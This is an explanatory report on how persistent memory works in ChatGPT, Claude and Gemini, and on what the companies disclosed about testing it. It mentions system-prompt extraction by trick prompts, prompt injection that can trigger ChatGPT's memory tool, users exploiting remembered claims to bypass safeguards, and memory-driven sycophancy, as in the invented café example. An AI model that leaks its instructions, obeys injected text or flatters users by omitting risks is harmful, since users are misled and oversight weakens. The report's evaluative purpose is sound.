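# Safety documentation for persistent memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 2024–2025

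## How chatbot memory works and when each product gained it

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots that let people converse with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage. At first, none of the three could use information from earlier conversations, so someone who explained her job on Monday had to explain it again on Tuesday. Between February 2024 and October 2025, each company gave its chatbot persistent memory, which is any feature that makes information from one conversation available in later ones.

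Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results. A model may behave differently when its input includes months of a person's history than it did in those tests. To judge whether anyone checked for that difference, readers need to know how each memory feature works and when it was released.

### Memory as added text

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the values of these weights, which then stay fixed until the developer trains the model again. To produce a reply, the model uses its weights to compute a continuation of its input text, also called the context. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains instructions that the developer writes and the user normally never sees, followed by the conversation so far, including the user's latest message. The model retains none of the conversation after it ends.

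Memory features do not change the model's weights. Software around the model stores text about the user and copies some of it into the input of a later conversation. A remembered fact can reach the weights only through training, which is separate from the memory feature. In its launch post, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI reserved the right to train on users' content, including memories, unless they switch that off. Such training would shape a later model for everybody and is not how ChatGPT recalls a user's name.

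### ChatGPT: notes first, then a profile

On 13 February 2024 OpenAI began testing saved memories in ChatGPT. These are short notes about the user, which the user can list and delete. A user could ask ChatGPT to save a note ("remember that I teach kindergarten") or let it pick up details unprompted.

The programmer Simon Willison revealed the mechanism within a day by getting ChatGPT to print its own system prompt. He reported in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that the prompt now described a tool named "bio", a function that the model can call by writing a specially addressed message. When something seems worth keeping, the model writes a note to "bio", and the surrounding software stores it. In later conversations, the software pastes the stored notes, each with a timestamp, into the system prompt under the heading "Model Set Context", according to the security researcher Johann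 Rehberger's post *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (Embrace The Red, 2025). Rehberger also warned that prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a web page or document as if the user had given them, could still trigger the tool without the user's consent.

ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it. On 15 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT began ranking saved memories by how recent they were and how often the user returned to the topic, and moving the less important ones "to the background". After that, the model presumably did not always receive every saved memory, though OpenAI did not state this.

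The larger change came on 10 April 2025 with chat-history memory, which draws on past conversations automatically, without the user asking ChatGPT to remember anything. Rehberger's investigation suggested that it works by placing a memory profile, a text summary of the user, in the model's input before it answers. This is simpler than searching old chats for relevant passages, which Willison had first assumed ChatGPT was doing. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a lightly redacted profile. Its four headings cover the user's preferences about responses, past topics, "helpful user insights" and usage data. The entries include a fondness for pelicans, the age of the account in weeks, the average message length, and a tally of "good" and "bad" interactions.

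These accounts are reconstructions, since OpenAI had not published the design, and a model can make errors when reproducing its own input. Still, Willison recognised his own habits in the printout. *How ChatGPT stores memories about you*, by deepakness, summarises a separate analysis by Manthan Gupta, which also describes ChatGPT receiving stored facts and a digest of recent chats as blocks of text before the current conversation. The two versions differ in detail, which is unsurprising because the product changes every few weeks. In 2026 OpenAI changed the design again, replacing the list of notes with a continually updated summary.

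ChatGPT's behaviour also fits the reconstruction. When Willison asked it to dress his dog in a pelican costume, the image included a sign he hadn't requested, reading "Half Moon Bay", the town where he lives. He also had to rerun a test of whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, because he realised it could already tell his location from earlier chats. Memory can affect a professional tester's results in the same way if they use an ordinary account.

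### Claude: search on request, then a daily summary

Anthropic started with the ability to search past conversations. Its *Release notes* date this feature to 11 August 2025, for the Max plan (its more expensive subscription for individuals) and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. Engadget's *Claude can now reference past chats, if you want it to* reported that, unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, Claude searched when asked and did not consult a standing profile of the user.

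*Claude Memory* (Willison, 2025), which builds on work by the developer Shlok Khemani, describes Claude's memory as two tools. One searches past conversations for a topic, and the other fetches recent ones in order of date. If a user asks what she decided about the budget, the model calls a tool, and the software adds passages from the old chats to the input. Until that call, the conversation contains nothing from earlier chats. The call appears on screen, so the user can see when old material has been added and roughly why. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, adds that the search setting is on by default and that a search started inside a project (a folder of related chats) covers only that project.

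A month later, Claude gained a form of memory much closer to OpenAI's. Anthropic introduced a memory summary for Team customers on 11 September 2025 and for Enterprise customers on 18 September. Software condenses the user's chats into this summary, updates it every 24 hours and supplies it to every new conversation outside a project. Each project has its own summary, which in the 2025 design was kept separate from the main one. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to teams at work* presented that separation as a safety measure as well as a convenience. Users could read the whole summary, edit it by telling Claude what to change, pause it, or erase it. Deleting a conversation removed its contents from the summary within a day.

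Claude's automatic memory reached individual subscribers on 23 October 2025, Max first and then Pro. MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) described it as opt-in, with separate switches for search and the summary. MacRumors dated the earlier Team and Enterprise launch to August, but Anthropic's own dated notes put it in September. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) confirmed that users could see and edit what it stored.

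Anyone checking these controls now needs to check the date of the page, because Anthropic changed how memory works in July 2026. It replaced the daily summary with individual entries that Claude updates during a chat, and it changed two of the 2025 rules. Chats outside a project can now draw on that project's memory unless the user closes the project off, and deleting a conversation no longer removes the entries that came from it. The default has also changed. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, says memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max users.

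### Gemini: four steps in nine months

Google's *Release Notes* for the Gemini app give the dates of its early memory features. From 19 November 2024, subscribers to Gemini Advanced, then the paid plan, could ask Gemini to remember facts and preferences, or type them into a "Saved Info" page. These are equivalent to saved memories, and Gemini displayed a notice when it used them. From 12 February 2025, the same subscribers could ask Gemini about an earlier chat and have it use that chat in its answer. On 13 March 2025, Google opened saved information to Gemini users generally, in more than 40 languages, and launched an experimental feature that used a person's Google Search history. To use the search history feature, a user had to pick "Personalization" from the menu of models and then grant permission.

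Until August 2025, Gemini drew on past chats only after the user took some action. That month, in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, Google introduced "personal context", a setting that lets Gemini pick up details and preferences from past chats and apply them without being asked. It was on by default and at first worked only with Gemini 2.5 Pro in selected countries. Google did not explain in the post whether the app builds a profile, as ChatGPT apparently did, or searches old chats each time, so outside testers have less information to work with.

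Who received the feature first is not entirely clear either. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* reported that both free and paying users would get it. But in *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*, a 2026 post for Canada, Google wrote that it had launched the setting for paid subscribers. The release notes don't settle the question because the 13 August 2025 entry covers only the new Temporary Chat.

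### The same question with memory off and on

An invented example shows how little has to change. A user asks whether to quit her job this month. The table shows the complete input in two cases. It shortens the developer's instructions to two sentences and formats the profile like ChatGPT's dated notes.

| Part of the input | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | You are a helpful assistant. Today is 5 May 2025. | You are a helpful assistant. Today is 5 May 2025. |
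| Memory profile, line 1 | (nothing) | 4 March 2025: User teaches at a kindergarten and has two children. |
| Memory profile, line 2 | (nothing) | 19 March 2025: User wants to open a café and finds friends too negative about it. |
| Memory profile, line 3 | (nothing) | 2 April 2025: User prefers encouraging answers without lists of risks. |
| User's message | Should I quit my job this month? | Should I quit my job this month? |

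The two columns show the same model tested with memory off and memory on, that is, without and with remembered information in its input. In the left column, the model has no information about a café, so it can only ask questions or speak generally. In the right column, it has facts that would support better advice (two dependants, a salary at stake), but also a stated preference that pushes it towards leaving out the risks those facts create. The preference is in the system prompt, where the developer gives instructions. Running both inputs many times and comparing the replies would help show whether the facts or the preference has more influence.

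A real profile is far longer than three lines, differs between users and grows from week to week, so there is no single memory-on state to test. A tester has to choose profiles, and the choice will affect the result.

### Launches, defaults and controls

Memory features generally reached Europe later. OpenAI opened saved memories to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers on 29 April 2024 except those in Europe and Korea, as The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces "Memory" feature for ChatGPT Plus users* (2024) reported. Both had the feature by early September, according to TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT memory now available in EU along with minor macOS app updates* (2024). The AiNews article *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Memory for More Personalized Conversations* listed the UK, the European Economic Area and Switzerland among the places where OpenAI also held back chat-history memory at launch, pending further regulatory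 review. By June 2025 the remaining difference was whether users were asked for consent. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reported that European users received a prompt, while the feature turned on automatically elsewhere for anyone who already had memory on.

| Date | Feature and recipients | On by default? | What the user could see and delete | Mode without memory |
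|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 Feb 2024 | ChatGPT saved memories: a small share of free and Plus users | Launch post mentions only turning it off | Full list of notes; delete one or all | Temporary chat |
| 29 Apr 2024 | The same: all Plus users outside Europe and Korea | User could switch it on or off; default not stated | As above | Temporary chat |
| 5 Sept 2024 | The same: Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise | As at launch | As above, with a notice at each update | Temporary chat |
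| 19 Nov 2024 | Gemini saved information: Advanced subscribers, in English | Held only what the user chose to share | Full list; edit or delete | None until August 2025 |
| 12 Feb 2025 | Gemini recall of past chats: Advanced subscribers, in English | Worked when the user asked | The chats themselves; delete them or turn off activity history | None until August 2025 |
| 13 Mar 2025 | Gemini saved information: users generally. Search history: an experiment on the web, then mobile | Search history off until the user gave permission | Saved items and search history | None until August 2025 |
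| 10 Apr 2025 | ChatGPT chat-history memory: Plus and Pro, with much of Europe excluded | On, unless the user had opted out of memory | No list of the profile; the user could ask ChatGPT, or turn the feature off | Temporary chat |
| 3 June 2025 | The same, in a short-term version: free users | On for those with memory on; by prompt in Europe | As above | Temporary chat |
| 11 Aug 2025 | Claude chat search: Max, Team and Enterprise | Setting on, but Claude searched only when asked | Each search, with links to the old chats | None until September 2025 |
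| 13 Aug 2025 | Gemini personal context: selected countries, 2.5 Pro first | On | Past chats; delete them or turn the setting off | Temporary Chat |
| 22 Aug 2025 | ChatGPT project-only memory: people creating projects, on the web and Windows | Off; chosen when creating a project | Existing memory controls | Temporary chat |
| 11 and 18 Sept 2025 | Claude memory summary: Team, then Enterprise | Off until the user enabled it | Whole summary; edit, pause or erase | Incognito chat |
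| 15 Oct 2025 | ChatGPT automatic ranking of saved memories: Plus and Pro, on the web | User could turn it off | Which notes had priority; earlier versions | Temporary chat |
| 23 Oct 2025 | Claude memory summary: Max, then Pro | Off until the user enabled it | Whole summary; edit, pause or erase | Incognito chat |

When OpenAI's memory became automatic, users could no longer see the stored text directly. Willison could browse and delete the 2024 notes, but in 2025 he needed a trick prompt to read his own profile. After ChatGPT failed to tell him how to opt out, he worked out that he could keep a silly conversation out of the profile by archiving the chat. Anthropic let users read its summary from the start, while Google directed users to the underlying chats.

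The products' temporary and incognito modes handle retention and memory differently. Google keeps a Temporary Chat for up to 72 hours. Claude's incognito chats stay out of memory, but on Team and Enterprise plans the organisation can still access them through data exports for at least 30 days. OpenAI's temporary chats originally did not use memory at all. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a 2026 help page, users now choose before starting whether such a chat can read existing memories. To test ChatGPT without memory, a tester has to select "Unpersonalized".

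### The tests and the documents that report them

A system card is a document in which a developer reports safety tests of a model or product. Google calls its versions model cards. Developers usually publish the card with a new model, and it is the main record outsiders have of what the developer tested before release.

The card is based on the developer's safety framework, its published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does at each level of risk. These frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Safety Framework from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind.

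Dangerous-capability tests provide much of the evidence for decisions under these policies. They check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A low score means little if the testers didn't try hard to get the model to perform well, so they work on drawing out the most it can do, for instance by giving it tools or many tries at a task. This is called elicitation.

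Propensity tests measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, such as whether it deceives or is sycophantic (excessively agrees with or flatters the user). The café example concerns propensity because a model may be able to list the risks of quitting a job but still leave them out for a user who has asked for encouragement in their profile.

### A new feature, the same model

A system card describes a model or product as it was when the developer tested it. Memory is part of the software around the model, so a company can change it without any training. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. ChatGPT then gained project-only memory on 22 August and automatic ranking of saved memories on 15 October. The Gemini app gained personal context in August 2025, and had offered an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro since March. None of these features required a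 new model, which is usually what prompts a developer to publish a new card.

Developers can still choose to repeat their tests after changing a product. On 15 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer and stated in its release notes that sycophancy had not risen on the internal tests described in the system card, though it gave no figures there. The entries for the two memory changes include no comparable statement, so it is unclear whether OpenAI ran such tests for them.

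The opposite mismatch also occurs, because stored text outlasts the model that helped to produce it. Willison's profile recorded that 63 per cent of his conversations were with o4-mini-high, 19 per cent with o3 and 7 per cent with GPT-4o. ChatGPT then added a single summary, built from all of these conversations, to new chats. A test result describes what a given user encountered on a given day only if it specifies the model, the version of the memory feature and the text in the profile.

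## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said about risk when they launched memory

When a company adds memory to a chatbot without releasing a new model, the launch announcement may be the first public account of what the company checked. Companies write these announcements to promote a feature, so readers should not expect detailed test results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each commented on risk in at least one announcement, though some comments are much more informative than others.

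### Five questions for a launch statement

A reviewer can put the same five questions to each announcement:

1. Which risk did the company name? "Safety" is too broad to test, whereas "memory may make the chatbot agree with a user's mistakes" can be tested.
2. What did the company test?
3. In which configuration (model, memory version and remembered text)?
4. What was the result?
5. What did the company change because of it?

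A company could answer all five questions in a short paragraph, such as this invented one: "We were worried that memory would make the chatbot less willing to correct people. We asked the release model 400 questions that each contained a false belief, once without memory and once with a profile showing that the user held the belief. The model went along with the belief in 8 per cent of answers without memory and 15 per cent with it. After we stopped storing opinions in the profile, the second figure fell to 9 per cent." Publishing something like this seems unlikely to harm a company.

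The announcements compared here date from February 2024 to January 2026. BGR's *Claude Memory Is Now Available To Pro And Max Subscribers* and Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* quoted the sentences about testing from Anthropic's announcement of its October 2025 memory expansion. In January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's Gmail, photos and other Google data. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced the feature, and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) described how it works and its known faults in more detail.

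| Announcement | Risk named | Test described | Configuration | Result | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Feb 2024 | Biases; remembering sensitive details such as health | None, though OpenAI was "taking steps" to assess bias | Not stated | Not stated | ChatGPT steered away from saving sensitive details unprompted |
| OpenAI, updates of Sept 2024, Apr 2025 and June 2025 | None | None | Not stated | Not stated | Sept 2024: a notice when memories change, after feedback from the trial |
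| Google, Aug 2025 | None, though some users may want a chat kept separate | None | Not stated | Not stated | None linked to a test |
| Anthropic, Sept 2025 | "New safety considerations", not specified | None; further testing promised | Not stated | Not stated | Work plans first; design meant to avoid sensitive topics |
| Anthropic, Oct 2025, as quoted by BGR and Engadget | Reinforcing harmful patterns; over-accommodation; helping users get round safeguards | Tests on wellbeing topics and edge cases | Not stated | Some responses "needed refinement" | "Targeted adjustments", not specified |
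| Woodward and Venkatachary for Google, Jan 2026 | Over-personalisation and seven other kinds of error | Internal testing, method not given | A beta version using Gemini 3; test data not described | Examples of errors, no rates | Model tuning, not specified |

"None" and "not stated" describe only the announcement, because a company may run internal tests that it leaves out of a blog post.

### OpenAI: two sentences in 2024, then controls

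OpenAI devoted two sentences of its February 2024 post to the risks of memory. It acknowledged that memory raised questions about what ChatGPT should remember and how it should use that information. It also said it was working to assess and reduce biases and to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information", such as health details.

At launch, OpenAI didn't say which biases it meant. It described the work as still under way and gave no findings. One obvious worry is that ChatGPT might give people different answers because of what it remembers about who they are. OpenAI later examined this in a study of remembered names.

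The second measure is more concrete, but it covers only what ChatGPT saves on its own initiative. If a user asks ChatGPT to remember her diabetes, it saves a note about it. "Steer" also suggests that OpenAI tried to instil a tendency, which could fail some of the time, and the post contains no estimate of how often. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT remembers that the user has a toddler who loves jellyfish, so details about small children were evidently acceptable. It is unclear from the post whether religion, debt or a criminal record counted as sensitive.

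OpenAI later added three updates at the top of the same page, but they add nothing about risk. In September 2024 it extended memory to more plans and made ChatGPT notify users when its memories changed. OpenAI attributed the notifications to feedback from "the earlier test", which is the closest any of its entries comes to answering the fifth question. But that test was a trial release to a small share of users, and OpenAI said its purpose was to learn how useful memory was. People could easily misread "we're testing memory" as a statement about safety.

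In April 2025, ChatGPT began to draw on all of a user's past conversations, whereas until then it had relied on notes. OpenAI explained how to switch this off but didn't mention health details, an omission that matters more in this update than in any other. If a user had discussed a diagnosis in 2024 and ChatGPT had followed its instructions not to save a note about it, the conversation was still in the account's history, and the new feature could draw on it. OpenAI didn't say whether the old restriction applied to the new feature. A reader might assume that it did, because the 2024 paragraph remained further down the page, but OpenAI had written that paragraph fourteen months earlier about a different mechanism.

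The short-term version of memory that OpenAI gave free users in June 2025 might well carry less risk. OpenAI did not say why it limited this version, and cost would explain the limit as well as safety would.

### Anthropic: workplaces first, then a report of testing

Anthropic said more about its reasons for a gradual release. In September 2025 it wrote that memory "introduces new safety considerations", which it didn't specify, and that it had designed the feature for work while "avoiding sensitive conversations and topics". It also promised to continue evaluating and testing memory across the different ways people use Claude before expanding availability, which outsiders could later check.

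Team and Enterprise customers received the automatic summary that month, and individual subscribers began receiving it in late October. Free users received it on 2 March 2026, according to Anthropic's release notes.

Anthropic's rollout may have been less cautious than its work-first order suggests. Individual subscribers on the Max plan could already use chat search to bring old conversations into new ones a month before the work-only phase began. The restriction to workplaces applied to the automatic summary, which is arguably riskier because it enters conversations without a request. Anthropic then expanded memory to individual subscribers only six weeks after the first Team release, which was long enough to run many automated tests but too short to observe how someone's conversations change over many months with memory on.

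By its own account, Anthropic kept its promise. In its October announcement, quoted by BGR, the company said it had tested "across sensitive wellbeing-related topics and edge cases" and looked at three possible effects of memory.

The first was reinforcing harmful patterns in conversations. A user might return every evening with the same conviction that his colleagues are plotting against him, and each new reply could build on the last. The second was over-accommodation, which is close to sycophancy. The third was enabling attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards. A user could, for instance, tell Claude in one conversation that he is a toxicologist and hope that the remembered claim loosens its answers about poisons in the next. (These illustrations are invented, as Anthropic gave none in the quoted passage.)

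These answer the first question much better than "safety considerations" does, because they identify effects that someone could measure by running the same conversations with memory on and off.

In the sentences that Engadget quoted, Anthropic also said its tests had found areas where Claude's responses "needed refinement" and that it had made "targeted adjustments to how memory functions". It made these changes before individual subscribers got the feature. Companies don't always admit such problems in a launch post, and the admission makes Anthropic's account more credible.

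The quoted passages contain no method or numbers. They don't specify the model, the length of the remembered history, the number of conversations, or whether Anthropic ran the same prompts without memory for comparison. They also don't explain the adjustments, which might, for example, have changed what went into the summary or how Claude was told to use it. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic added language to Claude's instructions when it introduced memory, which may have been part of the same work.

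Most important for a reviewer, the passages give no figures for how large the effects were at first or how much of them remained after the adjustments. Anthropic wrote that these iterations helped it offer "helpful and safe responses", and it may well have repeated the tests, but adjusting for a problem doesn't establish that the problem went away.

Anthropic's release notes for October 2025 and March 2026 announce that memory is available but don't mention testing. The July 2026 redesign replaced the daily summary with individual entries, so whatever Anthropic found about the summary may not hold for the entries.

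### How the press changed the October claim

Many readers would have learned about Anthropic's tests from news reports, which described the purpose of the tests differently. BGR quoted Anthropic as saying it had tested "whether" memory could cause harm. Engadget similarly paraphrased the aim as "to determine if" memory would lead to more sycophancy and harmful conversations. Axios reported that Anthropic tested "to confirm that memory wouldn't" do these things. The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces memory feature for Claude Pro and Maxinder function for Claude* likewise said Anthropic was "making sure it wouldn't".

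Anthropic said it tested whether problems occurred, not that it tested to confirm that they didn't, which would suggest that the tests had been passed. The next sentence of its announcement said that some responses had needed work. The Decoder mentioned that the company made adjustments, but Axios did not, so someone who read only the Axios article could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had looked for problems and found none.

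News coverage also described the third risk differently. Anthropic had asked whether memory could enable attempts to bypass its safeguards, presumably by users. Axios wrote that memory itself might "attempt to bypass safeguards", which sounds more like something the system would do than something a user would do. Those two risks would need different tests. Engadget's paraphrase didn't mention safeguards.

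Each article shortens a long sentence, as news reports do, and none is especially careless. Anyone assessing the release should still work from Anthropic's quoted words, and record the claim that the company tested for problems, found some and made changes.

### Google: settings in 2025, a list of faults in 2026

Gemini first became able to recall earlier chats on request in February 2025. *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced* (Citron, 2025) assured users that they controlled what information Google stored. Google emphasised control again six months later, when Gemini began to learn from past chats automatically. By recommending Temporary Chat for "private questions" or ideas outside one's usual style, Google at least acknowledged that people may not want every conversation to influence later ones.

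In its August post, Google did not describe any safety tests or mention any way memory might make Gemini's answers worse. It also did not present the gradual rollout as a precaution.

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2025), updated five days after the launch, included a warning that the launch post lacked. It said that with the feature on, Gemini "may use sensitive info you provided in your chats" to personalise its answers. It advised people to use a Temporary Chat for anything they didn't want Gemini to remember, or to delete the chat afterwards. The feature operated outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

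This disclosure is clear, and it describes nearly the opposite of OpenAI's stated aim in 2024, which was for ChatGPT to leave health details out of its notes unless the user asked. Google left it to users to keep such details from Gemini, so they must remember to withhold them before a conversation starts or delete them later. ConductAtlas's comparison of two versions of the notice shows that the warning remained after Google renamed the feature Memory. The legal basis in Europe did change. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists Memory among the features for which the company relies on consent where EU or UK data-protection law applies.

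Google's help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* also describes a filter that users don't control. Gemini won't save information when Google's systems detect a possible violation of Google's terms of service. The page doesn't indicate how well the filter works. The rest of the page explains how to add, edit and delete saved information.

At the January 2026 launch, by contrast, Woodward wrote that Google had tested the beta extensively to reduce mistakes but had not eliminated them. He also warned of "over-personalization", in which the model connects unrelated topics. In his example, Gemini might infer from hundreds of photos taken at a golf course that a user loves golf, when he was there because he loves his son, who plays.

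Venkatachary listed eight kinds of error, nearly all with an example. Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them. It may infer from a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user likes heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. After a divorce, it may suggest an anniversary dinner with the former partner. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the next day. He said Google had seen one of these errors, confusing the user with other people, in its own testing.

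The examples in Google's paper are more specific than anything OpenAI or Anthropic published at launch about how memory goes wrong, and a tester could easily turn each one into a test case. But Google gave no error rates, so a reader can't tell how often mistakes like the coffee-shop itinerary occur. The paper also mentions work to increase resistance to prompt injection but doesn't include a measurement.

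The errors on Google's list are also mostly failures of accuracy or tact. Anthropic's October announcement raised more serious possibilities, such as memory reinforcing a harmful pattern or weakening a safeguard, but the quoted passages give no examples. Venkatachary's list of known problems doesn't include sycophancy or the effect of memory on a user in distress. The closest he came was to describe a guardrail that Woodward also mentioned. Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, but will discuss them if asked.

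The January documents cover Personal Intelligence, a new product with access to far more data than the older memory of past chats, so they are not a late test report for August 2025. People had to opt in to connect their apps to the new product. Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* explained that the older memory, which is on by default, became one setting under the new brand. Personal Intelligence can also use past chats, so some of the listed errors probably affect the older feature too. Google didn't say which ones, or whether it had known of them in August.

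### How far controls and a phased release go

Anthropic called its separation of project memories a "safety guardrail" and presented the phased release as a way to deploy memory responsibly. Google wrote that trust comes from "transparency and control". Such measures can reasonably be considered part of safety as well as customer service.

A chatbot can't misuse a health detail that it never stored. Users who can read their profiles may notice an error and correct it before it distorts months of advice. Keeping memories separate by project limits how far a mistake can spread. A limited release exposes fewer people to a fault before the company finds it, and provides evidence from real profiles, which testers can't fully imitate. A company that waited to test every kind of profile would never release the feature.

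User controls don't show how a memory feature behaves when it is on. An off switch would work equally well whether memory doubled sycophancy or had no effect on it. Controls also depend on the user noticing a problem. An unwanted steakhouse recommendation is easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice that a chatbot has become too agreeable, because this may feel like being understood. The users most affected may be the least inclined to turn memory off.

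The controls can also fail. One of the eight errors Venkatachary lists is that Gemini may overlook corrections. For example, a user says he doesn't usually eat steak, and a week later Gemini suggests a steakhouse again. Gemini normally labels answers that draw on saved information, but Google warns that the label is sometimes wrong, so it may mislead users about whether memory influenced an answer.

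Deleting a memory can even remove a protection. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, described Claude's editable memory in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) as a real privacy feature but also a "safety trade-off". Teenagers can delete what Claude remembers about them and then get less restricted answers. Anthropic could reduce this risk by preventing users from seeing or editing such information, but memory would then be less transparent. A company has to find out how often each problem occurs, because adding another control can't resolve such a conflict.

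Phased releases are similarly limited, because they produce evidence only if the company measures the right outcomes among the users it needs to learn about. Anthropic probably can't learn much about people who talk to Claude alone at night from office workers who use it for client notes and product plans, which may be why it promised to test different uses before expanding. OpenAI wrote that its first phase was meant to measure usefulness. Outsiders can consider anything a company learned about safety from a trial only once the company publishes it.

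Woodward noted that Google lets users regenerate a response without personalisation, so anyone can compare the two answers as a rough test of the feature's effect. One comparison proves little, because a model's replies vary between attempts. A few hundred comparisons, with the results published, would answer many of the questions that the launch statements leave open.

### Claude's rules on sensitive topics, August 2026

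In August 2026, Anthropic published a more specific disclosure, which describes three levels of rules for what Claude may store about sensitive subjects.

By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar topics. If a user turns on the setting "include sensitive topics in memory", Claude may remember, for example, a gluten allergy and use it when suggesting recipes. Claude displays a notice each time it saves a sensitive detail. Turning the setting on doesn't add sensitive details from earlier conversations. Even with the setting on, Claude doesn't store government identification numbers, criminal history, immigration status or anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy, and it tells the user when it can't save such information.

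In September 2025 Anthropic had said only that it designed memory to avoid sensitive topics. Its new rules list the categories and set a default for each. They are more detailed than OpenAI's single example of health details in 2024 or Google's general warning in 2025, and they matter more now that memory is on by default for individual users.

They still leave the third and fourth questions unanswered, because Anthropic published no figures on how reliably Claude follows them. The categories are also hard to apply when a request reveals health information indirectly. "Keep Tuesday afternoons free, I have dialysis" is a scheduling request, but it reveals the same thing as "Remember that I have kidney disease." Claude could store the free afternoon, the reason for it, or neither.

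Outsiders can test this without Anthropic's help. A tester could leave the sensitive-topics setting off, mention dialysis while asking Claude to plan a week, and then check the list of topics in the memory settings to see what Claude kept. Repeating this with a few hundred indirect remarks about health, religion and politics would give a failure rate for each category.

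## Whether dangerous-capability tests covered models with memory switched on

The launch statements did not describe any dangerous-capability tests, which developers normally report in system cards. If those tests covered only a model without memory, readers need a reason to believe that months of remembered conversations would not make the model more dangerous.

In its cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported no dangerous-capability test in which the model's input included a user's remembered history. OpenAI may have run such tests without publishing them. The cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and those for later models such as Claude Opus 5, need the same check before anyone draws a conclusion about Anthropic or Google.

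### How to find the tested configuration

Developers seldom describe the whole test configuration in one place, so reviewers have to piece it together from notes, captions and summaries of outside testers' work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, gives extensive detail but omits memory.

| What to look for | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5's capability tests |
|---|---|
| Model version | Mostly gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before answering. Some outside tests used versions dated 13 and 26 July |
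| System prompt | Not reproduced for the biology or cybersecurity tests |
| Tools | Web browsing in some tests, with certain sites blocked; a Linux computer with hacking tools in others |
| Length | Up to 50 turns per challenge in one set of outside tests; 16 attempts at each of OpenAI's own hacking puzzles. Amount of text in the input not given |
| Memory | Not mentioned |

The version dated 26 July was "helpful-only", meaning OpenAI had trained it not to refuse requests. Testers use such versions because a refusal would hide what a model can do.

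OpenAI noted twice that it had run its capability tests at the model's maximum verbosity, which produced longer answers than the "high" setting then available to developers. It also warned that scores can vary with verbosity. It made no similar statement about memory, so it is unclear whether the tests covered models with memory switched on.

When a developer doesn't mention memory, how testers accessed the model can suggest whether it was on. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risk, tested GPT-5 through the API, which lets outside software send text directly to the model. Memory is a feature of the ChatGPT product, so SecureBio almost certainly tested without it. Other outside testers examined GPT-5's safeguards inside ChatGPT, where memory could have been on, but a new test account would have started with no stored memories.

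Searching a system card for the word "memory" can mislead. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it turns up "memory safety" flaws, which are errors in how a program uses a computer's memory. A search for "across conversations" turns up automated systems that look for unsafe patterns in people's chats. That safeguard is not evidence of whether the tested model could draw on old chats.

### What OpenAI's cards contain

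| Card | Configuration of the capability tests | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Helpful-only version in many biology tests; browsing in some; some outside experts worked through ChatGPT | Tested without, judging by the product, which launched with memory disabled. Testers' own settings not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | Ordinary and helpful-only versions; maximum verbosity; browsing or a Linux computer in some tests | Not stated. Almost certainly tested without in the tests through the API |
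| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Three models; scores at several levels of reasoning effort; some research tasks lasting days | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, appendix of September 2026 on "dots" | No new biology or cybersecurity capability scores; refers readers to Astra's | No capability test in the appendix |

ChatGPT agent could browse the web, run code and use connected accounts. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI disabled memory at launch so that attackers could not use prompt injection to steal remembered data. Capability tests run without memory therefore matched the product that users received. OpenAI added that it might revisit the decision. If it turned memory on, those tests would no longer match the product, even if the model stayed the same.

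The same card shows how easily a configuration can change unintentionally. While SecureBio was testing it, the agent apparently stopped carrying out long chains of searches, reasoning and code, and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. On the affected questions it scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model. If SecureBio hadn't noticed, readers could have mistaken a change in the product for a limit on what the model could do.

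### An agent's notes and a user's history

Some agents keep notes while they work. A model looking for a flaw in a program might note which files it has searched and read the note the next day. These notes start with the task and concern only it. Consumer memory may go back years and mix a user's chemistry course with her divorce and her holiday plans, so a test with one kind of memory is weak evidence about the other.

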